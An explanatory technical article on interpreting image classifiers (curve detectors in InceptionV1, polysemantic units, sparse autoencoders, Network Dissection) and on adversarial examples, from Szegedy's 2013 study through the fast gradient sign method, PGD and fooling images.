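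Weights without such a pattern, or large weights from units unrelated to lines and curves, would have counted against the researchers' account. Instead, the main connections run from Gabor filters to rough lines, then to lines and simple curves, and finally to the ten curve detectors. The next layer uses these to build detectors for spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit for dog heads. Over three layers, one set of units detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. Further on, a unit that combines a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side. So some of InceptionV1's units represent how parts are arranged, although the example doesn't show how much the network's labels depend on them.

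This way of reading weights simplifies the network somewhat. InceptionV1 compresses its channels before applying the larger filters, and the researchers multiply the two sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU in between. Each unit also has many small weights that nobody has interpreted. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much these matter.

### Writing the weights by hand

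If the account of the circuit is right, someone who understands it should be able to build a curve detector without training a network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report doing this in *Curve Circuits*. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of them set about 50,000 parameters without looking at the original weights. This was feasible because many of the units are rotated copies of one another. Shah estimates that this reduces the amount to be understood by a factor of about 50.

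The handmade units responded to drawn curves much like the natural ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, because a circuit built from an explanation that left out a necessary step would not work. But the handmade version did not handle varied colours and textures as the original does, so the explanation is incomplete. Matching responses also don't prove that the two circuits work in the same way. The evidence for that is the similar patterns in the learned weights.

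### Units with several meanings

Many units don't allow this kind of analysis. For example, diverse visualisations of unit 55 in mixed4e had no obvious common theme. The unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. If two connected units each have five meanings, the weight between them could connect any of 25 pairs of meanings.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" found a possible reason why some units respond to unrelated things in the car detector's circuit. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, rather than giving it a separate unit. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually still distinguish them. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a layer represent more features than it has units by using overlapping directions in its activation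 space.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It takes in a layer's activations at one position, x, and rewrites them as

```
x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ...
```

Each d is a learned direction, each f measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present, and b is a constant. There are usually several times as many directions as units in the layer. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the f values, which pushes most of them to zero.

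Suppose a layer has two units but stores three features, with directions (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for dogs and (0.6, 0.8) for cars. Both units are polysemantic because cars also activate each of them. If the activations are (3, 4), the autoencoder could reconstruct them as 3 of "cat" plus 4 of "dog", or as 5 of "car". Both reconstructions are exact, but the f values sum to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for "car".

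The autoencoder could lower its sparsity penalty without becoming sparser by making the directions longer and the f values smaller. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, prevented this by multiplying each f in the penalty by the length of its direction. Gorton trained autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as inputs. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often, because most positions show background and produce little activation.

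In tests with drawn curves, some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between the ten units. The layer already represented these orientations, but spread over several units.

Unit 359, one of the units that respond to two orientations, split mainly into three features: one for each of the two curves and one for both. Gorton suspected that the double feature was an error introduced by the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. As the penalty rose, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

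One unit in the second layer, which earlier researchers had been unable to classify, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. To avoid judging features only by the images that activated them most strongly, Gorton sampled photographs from ten levels of activation. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and presents examples without measuring how common such results are. In mixed3b, Gorton first trained only on the units with 5×5 filters, then found that many features also involve units with other filter sizes. An autoencoder trained on units with one filter size can therefore leave features mixed.

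### One circle instead of many detectors

It is not obvious how many curve detectors there are to find. Suppose the layer represents a curve's orientation θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. A unit that computes ReLU(cos θ − 0.8) is active only within about 37 degrees of its preferred orientation. Five evenly spaced units of this kind cover the circle, but an autoencoder with narrower features might divide the same circle into fifty parts.

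In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argue that this happened in InceptionV1. Their version of the autoencoder groups directions into blocks and limits the number of active blocks instead of single directions, so it can use one block for a feature that varies continuously. A single block stayed active for curves of every orientation.

Fel and colleagues gave this block 16 dimensions, although a circle fits in two. As a drawn curve rotated, the block's output followed a closed loop. They split this loop into components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on in a full turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second component has the same value when the curve is turned by 180 degrees, and Fel and colleagues think this is why some curve units respond to a curve in both orientations.

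If they are right, neither the ten units nor Gorton's additional features are the natural parts of the layer. The curve family remains real, but the claim in *Zoom In* that each feature corresponds to one direction would need revising, because the curve feature would occupy several. The result concerns the layer's activations, and it has not yet been shown that later layers use them as a single circle.

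### Deeper layers and other networks

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studied deeper layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Its autoencoders keep only the 32 largest f values at each position and have no penalty. Bozoukov found features for animals facing left or right, body parts and particular kinds of dog. In one small circuit, a left-facing and a right-facing feature feed into a more general animal feature, much like the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues found among single units.

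Results on other convolutional networks are mixed. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an autoencoder on a ConvNeXt that identifies aircraft. Several features matched recognisable aircraft parts, and Sharma measured how suppressing selected features changed the class logits. But some features were still polysemantic, and they located parts only coarsely.

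*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies a convolutional network trained on more than 100,000 images of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and Parkinson's patients. Some of the network's channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two structures inside cells, and a sparse autoencoder separated the two responses. The version used for interpretation had about three active features at a time and left 72% of the variance in the activations unexplained. A simple classifier could still identify the healthy cells and three disease mutations from these features with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 90.3% from the network's own activations. The features therefore kept most of the information that distinguishes the classes but discarded much else that the layer represents.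 With a weaker penalty and about 13 active features, the unexplained share fell to 24%.

Some evidence also supports the claim that different networks learn similar features. Olah and colleagues show curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, although they call their evidence anecdotal. More recently, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used drawn curves to measure the preferred angles of curve-detecting features in transformers, whose design is quite different from that of convolutional networks.

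### Months of work for ten units

Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve family in a week, but it took them months. Very few other families of units have been studied as closely. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes one of them, a family of units that respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers hadn't expected such units to exist, so the approach can reveal features that nobody predicted.

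Curves are also an unusually easy case, because they are simple to draw and the circuit consists largely of rotated copies. Testing a dog-head detector in the same way requires three-dimensional models of dogs. Even deciding what a unit detects is harder in the next layer, mixed4a. Unit 406 there responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, but before photographs showed this, it looked like a detector for upward curves with puzzling responses at two other angles.

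Cammarata and colleagues reply that such effort is usually unnecessary, because visualisations and photographs reveal a family's main function within seconds. They had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. But they chose this family partly because it looked easy to study. People in the Tübingen experiments did badly at predicting how randomly chosen units respond to less extreme photographs, so a first impression is probably less reliable for a typical unit.

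Sparse autoencoders can make individual features easier to interpret, but they also leave more features to examine. Bozoukov's autoencoders had 16 features for every unit in a layer, and the paper gives examples instead of a full catalogue.

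## The 2013 study that found adversarial examples

The research on curve detectors treats single units as the natural parts of a network to study. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already questioned this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They reported that a random mixture of units seems to have as clear a meaning as a single unit, and that a barely visible change to a photograph can make a network give almost any label. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Their co-authors included Dumitru Erhan, who had helped develop activation maximisation, and Rob Fergus, who had helped develop the deconvnet.

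### Single units and random directions

Let φ(x) be the list of activations that a layer produces for an image x. Szegedy and his co-authors compared two searches:

```
single unit:        x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩   over x in I
random direction:   x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), v⟩    over x in I
```

Here I is a set of images that the network did not train on, argmax picks the image with the largest value, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The list eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the first search finds the image that activates unit i most strongly. The list v contains random weights, so the second search finds the image with the largest weighted sum of all the units' activations.

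Suppose a layer has two units, and three photographs give activations of (10, 0), (0, 9) and (7, 7). The first photograph excites unit 1 most and the second excites unit 2 most. Weighting the activations by v = (0.6, 0.8) and adding them gives 6, 7.2 and 9.8, so the third photograph scores highest.

The researchers ran both searches on AlexNet and on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They printed the top images for a few units and a few random directions. The top images for one MNIST unit seemed to share round strokes at the bottom of the digit, and those for one random direction seemed to share a loop at the lower left. The images for random directions looked as coherent as those for units, so Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies mostly in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

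Their evidence was visual inspection. They didn't count how often each kind of row was coherent, or ask people to judge the rows without knowing which kind they were seeing. Almost any direction can also be expected to produce coherent rows, because similar images tend to produce similar activations, so their weighted sums are close whatever the weights are. If a white dog scores highest, other white dogs probably score high too.

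### Scoring units against labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced inspection with counting. Their method, *Network Dissection*, uses a collection of images called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they mark which part of an image shows, for example, a lamp.

For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It then enlarges the unit's feature maps to the size of the images, marks the regions above that level, and compares them with the labelled regions for each concept. The score, called intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pixels in both sets of regions divided by the number in at least one of them, counted over the whole dataset. If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, dogs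 cover 3,000 and the overlap is 400, the score for "dog" is 400/3,600, or 0.11.

A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This is a lenient standard, since two regions of equal size pass it when they share 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. They summarised each layer by counting the different concepts for which it had at least one detector.

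They also asked people whether the labels fitted. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, raters accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people. The raters judged only units that people had already found interpretable. In the first layer they accepted 37% of the labels, because Broden has few concepts that suit such simple units.

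### Rotating the axes

The activations of a layer with two units can be drawn as points on a plane, with one axis for each unit. Rotating the axes gives each point new coordinates without moving the points. If one unit responds to lamps and the other to dogs, a 45-degree rotation can produce an axis that responds equally to both. In a layer with 256 units, a random rotation makes every new axis a mixture of all 256.

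Bau and his co-authors randomly rotated the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, and the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller falls. If units were no more meaningful than random directions, a rotation should change which concepts have detectors but not how many do.

The rotation removes no information, because the next layer can reverse it. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained AlexNet's later layers from scratch on rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining on the original activations. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and detected fewer concepts in both.

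Their examples suggest why inspection had been misleading. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random mixture looked highly consistent, but over the whole dataset the mixture matched the concept less well than a single unit did.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate a related problem in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Suppose a unit is active for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The three images that activate it fit both "pet" and "animal", so they can't be used on their own to choose between the labels. IoU also counts the animals that don't activate the unit, so "pet" scores 1 and "animal" scores 3/6. Of the 18 measures they tested, IoU was one of the few that passed two basic checks, while checking a label only against strongly activating inputs failed.

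*Network Dissection* therefore refutes the claim that units are no different from random directions, at least for the layers it tested. It can't test fully connected layers, which have no feature maps to compare with labelled regions. Colin and colleagues also object that the method recognises only the concepts in Broden, and that it equates matching a concept with being understandable. But the method would miss a clear meaning that Broden lacks in an original unit as well as in a rotated axis, so this limitation is unlikely to explain a fall of 80%.

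The article *Feature Visualization* reports experience consistent with both studies: random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do.

### Why units differ from other directions

The most likely reason is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the units' axes a special role in the calculation. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this by testing networks whose activation functions favour other directions. After training, the activations clustered around those directions instead of the units' axes.

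Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of concepts AlexNet's units detected, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and his co-authors suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

Separately trained networks also tend to develop similar units. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) found that the units of two networks match better than rotated axes do, even in deep layers, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found agreement between networks of different designs, and between networks and brains.

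De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that an axis can recur without meaning anything to people. They tested both properties in 12 language models. The models' own axes did slightly better than random rotations on both, but worse than the best rotation the researchers could find.

Units are probably not the best directions in image networks either. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, sorted the activation patterns in an early layer of a ResNet-50 into clusters and used each cluster's centre as a direction. The top images for these directions resembled one another more than those for single units did. That measure has the same weakness as the 2013 inspection, but the new directions were also more predictable than single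 units when the test images activated them less strongly. So part of the 2013 conclusion still holds, because much of what a layer represents doesn't line up with single units. The polysemantic units in InceptionV1 also suggest this. Even so, a unit is much easier to interpret than a random direction.

### The smallest change that gives a chosen label

The experiments on adversarial examples started from an image x that the network classified correctly and a wrong label l. Szegedy and his co-authors looked for the smallest change r that would produce this label:

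```
minimise ‖r‖₂   subject to   f(x + r) = l   and   x + r in [0, 1]ᵐ
```

Here f(x + r) is the label the network gives the altered image, and m is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps every value between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), so the result is still a valid image.

For example, take an image with two pixels, (0.4, 0.7), and a classifier that changes its label when 3x₁ + 4x₂ reaches 5. The sum for this image is 4. Changing the label would take an increase of about 0.33 in the first pixel alone or 0.25 in the second alone. The smallest change that works is (0.12, 0.16), which has a length of 0.2.

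A deep network has no such simple boundary, so the researchers solved an easier problem:

```
minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l)   subject to   x + r in [0, 1]ᵐ
```

The loss is low when the network gives the altered image the label l. The number c controls how heavily changes to the image are penalised. If c is too high, the best solution barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If c is very low, the label changes, but the image may change more than it needs to. The researchers therefore searched for a value of c at which the image changed just enough to get the label l, solving the problem for each value with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based method. This would find the smallest change exactly if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a network's loss isn't, so a smaller change may exist.

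The researchers found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. They displayed randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly but labelled "ostrich" after they were altered. The average distortion over 64 examples was a root mean square (the square root of the average squared change per pixel) of 0.0065, which is less than 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The researchers had to magnify the differences tenfold to display them.

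The method also worked on a network with about a billion weights that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images. The researchers trained a simple car detector on its last layer, and the detector failed to recognise slightly altered images of cars.

Random changes reduce accuracy far less than adversarial ones. On MNIST, adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of several small networks to 0%. When the researchers added Gaussian noise (random amounts drawn from a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, the digits were hardly readable but accuracy was still 51%. Testing a network with random noise can therefore give a very misleading idea of how stable it is.

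Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, offered some protection but made classification much less accurate. For a linear classifier, raising the penalty increased the distortion needed to fool it from 0.062 to 0.14, and the error on ordinary test images from 7.4% to 20%.

### How far a change can grow

To see how such small changes could have such large effects, Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each of AlexNet's layers can amplify a change in its input. The limits were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. ReLU and max pooling can't amplify a change. Multiplying the eight limits gives about 790,000, leaving aside AlexNet's normalisation layers.

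A real change grows much less than this, because it would reach the limit only if each layer turned it into exactly the pattern that the next layer stretches most. The calculation shows only that these limits don't rule out adversarial examples. A small enough product of the limits would have guaranteed that tiny changes couldn't alter the label, and the researchers suggested penalising large limits during training.

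They also trained a small MNIST network on a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone. The improvement appeared only when they altered each layer's activations as well as the images. They didn't report whether the trained network was harder to fool.

Szegedy and his co-authors had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. They suggested that such images form pockets that are extremely improbable but lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. This would explain why test sets don't contain them, but not why training produces them. Szegedy and Ian Goodfellow, another co-author, soon helped develop a simpler explanation and a much faster attack.

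### Examples that fool other networks

To test whether adversarial examples exploit accidents of one network's training, the researchers made examples for six MNIST classifiers and tested each set on the other five. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons fooled a network with two hidden layers of 100 in 20.3% of cases. Examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one in 6.6% of cases. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than either set of distortions, caused no errors in either network. Examples made for the linear classifier with the strongest weight decay fooled the same two networks nearly half the time, but their distortions were more than twice as large.

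A second experiment varied the training data. The researchers split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves. Networks A and B trained on the first half and had different layer sizes. Network C trained on the second half and had the same layer sizes as A. The table gives the percentage of test images each network got wrong after the researchers enlarged the distortions from about 0.06 to 0.1.

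| Examples made for | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first half) | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| B (first half, other layer sizes) | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| C (second half, same layer sizes as A) | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| None (random noise of the same size) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Adversarial examples made for A fooled C in 43% of cases, although the two networks had no training images in common. Examples made for either A or B fooled the other almost every time despite the networks' different layer sizes, so in this experiment sharing training data mattered more than sharing a design.

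Transfer was much weaker before the researchers enlarged the distortions. Network A's examples caused error rates of 26.2% in B and 5.9% in C, compared with about 2.5% for noise. The smallest change that fools one network only just crosses that network's decision boundary, so it's unsurprising that it often doesn't cross another's.

The networks in these transfer experiments were small classifiers of handwritten digits, and none was convolutional. The researchers had only a first impression from AlexNet that convolutional networks might behave similarly. The study therefore showed that adversarial examples can transfer, but not how often they do so between large image networks.

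### Earlier attacks on malware detectors

Security researchers had for years studied how people, particularly spammers, evade classifiers. Earlier in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues had published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which also used gradients to change an input until a classifier got it wrong.

Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing a keyword can break a file, so the attack only added keywords. With 5 to 10 additions, it almost always got past a linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. They also simulated an attacker who couldn't see inside the detector. This attacker collected 100 files, obtained the detector's classifications of them, used these to train a substitute classifier, and attacked the substitute. The resulting files got past the real detector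 only slightly less often, so transfer between classifiers was already a practical method of attack.

Neural networks at first seemed harder to evade, because the gradient was close to zero for many malicious files, so the search barely moved. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that favours inputs resembling known harmless files, and the attack succeeded much more often. They also demonstrated the term on an MNIST image of a 3, which they altered so that a classifier would read it as a 7. Without the term, the altered digit fooled the classifier but hardly looked like a 7, whereas adding the term made it look like a mixture of the two digits. Like the priors in activation maximisation, the term keeps the search near realistic images.

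Szegedy's study found that changes too small to notice could fool the best image classifiers of the time, and that an adversarial example can also fool a network trained on entirely different images.

### Close to ordinary photographs

Adversarial examples also reveal a weakness in searching for the images that activate a unit most. Szegedy and his co-authors noted that these images do not explain what a layer does with the rest of its possible inputs. The search covers only I, a set of real images, so it misses the slightly altered photographs of other things that AlexNet also labels "ostrich". Someone who looked only at the photographs with the highest "ostrich" logits would probably see ostriches and call this output an ostrich detector.

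*Network Dissection* doesn't solve this problem. It scores a unit over a whole dataset instead of a few top images, but the dataset still consists of unaltered photographs, so a unit could match the labelled dogs well and also respond strongly to a slightly altered bus.

The 2013 experiments recorded the networks' final labels, not the responses of single units. But the logits depend on the image only through the layer before them, so an adversarial example must change the activations in that layer enough to alter the label. The study doesn't show which units change, or whether the units with the most coherent top images are more stable than the rest.

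The theorem that Geirhos and colleagues later proved does not establish how often training produces units whose peaks are misleading. The ostrich images show that class outputs can have misleading peaks very close to ordinary photographs. Synthesised images are unlikely to reveal this, because the constraints that make them legible also suppress the faint patterns that can change a label. *Feature Visualization* describes the choice of constraints as a spectrum from adversarial examples, which have no constraints, to real photographs.

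## The panda image and the linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) argued that adversarial examples work because networks behave too much like a weighted sum of the pixels, and a weighted sum of very many inputs is easy to shift. Early explanations had instead blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

### Many tiny changes that add up

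Suppose a score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ, where the x's are pixel values, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. Changing pixel i by ηᵢ changes the score by wᵢηᵢ. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker uses the whole budget on every pixel and matches the sign of each change to the sign of the weight:

```
best change:          η = ε × sign(w)
shift in the score:   ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + ... + |wₙ|)
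```

With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, changing the inputs by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 raises the score the most, by 0.35.

The shift grows with the number of pixels, even if the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. A colour image 224 pixels on each side has 150,528 values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The most effective change then shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If the score is the difference between two classes' logits, this multiplies the odds between them by more than 350.

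If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the changes cancel. The typical shift falls by a factor of √n, here 388, to √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015. This fits the 2013 finding that random noise does far less damage than an adversarial change of the same size.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

Near a given image, a deep network's input gradient plays the part of the weights, so Goodfellow and his co-authors applied the same formula to the gradient of the loss:

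```
x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)
```

They called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one backward pass per image, whereas the 2013 attack required solving an optimisation problem several times.

The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph that GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The attack used an ε of 0.007, which is one brightness level on that network's scale. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The attack was meant only to raise the loss for "panda", not to produce the label "gibbon". The network labelled the pattern of changes alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence.

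The paper reports its error rates on smaller images. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

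These changes are much larger than the panda's. On MNIST, a change of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, which is clearly visible, though the digits remain easy to read. For ImageNet, the paper shows the panda but gives no error rate.

### What the linear view explains

A single step based on the gradient at the starting point often fools the network. This is good evidence that networks are close to linear over the distances involved, because such a step should often fail if they were extremely non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image of one digit along the attack direction by increasing ε. The logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that adversarial examples form tiny pockets.

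The linear view also offers an explanation for transfer. A change succeeds if it points roughly along the gradient and is large enough, so if two networks have learned similar weights, a direction that fools one will probably fool the other. To test this, the researchers gave a maxout network's adversarial examples to two simpler MNIST classifiers. When both the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near a particular point, chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. But across all of the maxout network's mistakes, the linear classifier gave the same answer only 54.6% of the time, so shared linear behaviour explains only part of the transfer.

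The RBF network also misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial examples made for it, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%. Its response fades with distance from the images it has learned, whereas a linear score keeps rising. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper versions well.

### Large compared with what?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, criticised the calculation with 150,528 inputs for comparing the attack with random noise rather than with the difference between one class and another. If an image has more pixels, the attack can shift the score further, but the score itself also grows, so the ratio of the shift to the score may stay the same.

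A linear classifier was trained to tell 3s from 7s, once on the original 28×28 digits and once on copies enlarged to 200×200, which have about fifty times as many inputs. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a root mean square change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100×100 pixels and has random noise in its left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave each of the 5,000 pixels on the right a weight near 1. With ε = 1/255, the best attack shifts the classifier's score by about 20, but the score must move by about 2,500 to reach the boundary. A shift that large would turn black into mid-grey, and a person would then be unsure of the class too.

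Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data. Suppose each image has two pixels, where x₁ is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and x₂ is always almost exactly 0. A classifier that checks whether x₁ + 10x₂ exceeds 0.5 makes no mistakes on such data. But raising x₂ by just over 0.05 is enough to change the label of an image at (0, 0), while x₁ would have to rise by just over 0.5. Testing on ordinary images doesn't reveal the problem, because x₂ barely varies in them.

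Enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding detail, so the experiment with 3s and 7s may be weak evidence about photographs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank detailed images to several smaller sizes and attacked a variety of deep networks at each size. The higher the resolution, the less distortion they needed for a given success rate. So the number of inputs seems to matter in practice, although they couldn't tell whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the design of the networks.

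Another objection concerns the word "linear". Goodfellow and his co-authors expected that models would need to be more non-linear to resist attacks. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training makes networks behave far more linearly around the training images. Penalising curvature directly gave about as much robustness as adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) likewise obtained robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with a penalty that encourages linear behaviour.

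These results rule out "too linear" as a complete explanation, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. The shift in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so dividing every weight by ten reduces it from 5.9 to 0.59 and leaves the score as linear as before. A steep slope near the image makes a network vulnerable. A robust network can be linear and nearly flat there, provided its output changes further away, between the classes.

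Even untrained networks can have adversarial examples. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that, for most ReLU networks with random weights and layers of decreasing size, most inputs have an adversarial example at a distance of the order of the input's norm divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For a 224-pixel photograph, √d is again 388. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proved the claim in its title, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the result to more layers. These proofs help to explain why attacks are so easy, but because they concern untrained networks, they don't explain why training on a million photographs fails to remove the weakness.

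Other researchers look for the cause in the training data or in the way networks store features. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), the field still has no consensus.

### Repeating the step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones:

```
start at x′ = x, or at a random point within the budget
repeat:
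    x′ = x′ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x′)
    move any pixel that is more than ε from its value in x back to that limit
```

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The last line is the projection, which keeps the image within the attacker's budget. The image must also stay within the valid range of pixel values. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, with ε = 4 and α = 3. The first step raises it to 103 and the second to 106, which the projection reduces to 104. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the pixel to 101.

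PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can change direction. If the loss peaks when a pixel is two levels brighter and falls beyond that, one step of four levels overshoots, while steps of one level end up near the peak. In an exactly linear model, the gradient's signs would never change, and repeating the step would gain nothing over the fast gradient sign method. PGD's advantage over a single step therefore indicates how far a network departs from linearity within the budget.

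PGD can miss adversarial examples too. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report the accuracy of a 101-layer ResNet trained on three-step PGD examples. It classified 71.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, and 46.5% after 100 steps of PGD with ε = 4/255. Its accuracy was only 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. A network's accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against a perfect attacker.

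### Confident labels for meaningless images

PGD starts from a photograph and stays close to it. Without that restriction, the same kind of search can produce images that a person can't recognise as anything. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) called these fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*.

They made most of them by artificial evolution, which doesn't need a gradient. A program repeatedly altered images at random and, for each class, kept the image that had received the highest confidence so far. One version altered pixels independently and produced images that looked like television static. The other altered a small formula that computes the colour at each position, which produced symmetrical, repeating patterns.

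On MNIST, evolved images of static and of regular patterns both reached 99.99% confidence for every digit. On ImageNet, static was harder to evolve. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the static images across the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, though 45 classes reached at least 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence for real photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%, so high confidence did not reliably indicate that an image contained an object.

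Nguyen and colleagues then made fooling images by gradient ascent. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient that raises a class's probability until it reached 99.99%. Simonyan and colleagues had used nearly the same method to visualise classes, but they maximised the logit instead of the probability and added a penalty on the image. Nguyen's images were mostly unrecognisable. When his group shrank the pixel values slightly at each step, the images became more recognisable and average confidence fell to 98.6%. With stronger smoothing, some became clearer still, but many never reached 99%. The same program can therefore produce class visualisations or fooling images, depending on its settings.

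Goodfellow and colleagues replied that, at least for small images, evolving the images is unnecessary. They fed random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and it assigned some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases. On CIFAR-10, adding one gradient step to random noise made the network predict a chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. They concluded that the elaborate patterns in the evolved images came from the search method and were not needed to fool a network.

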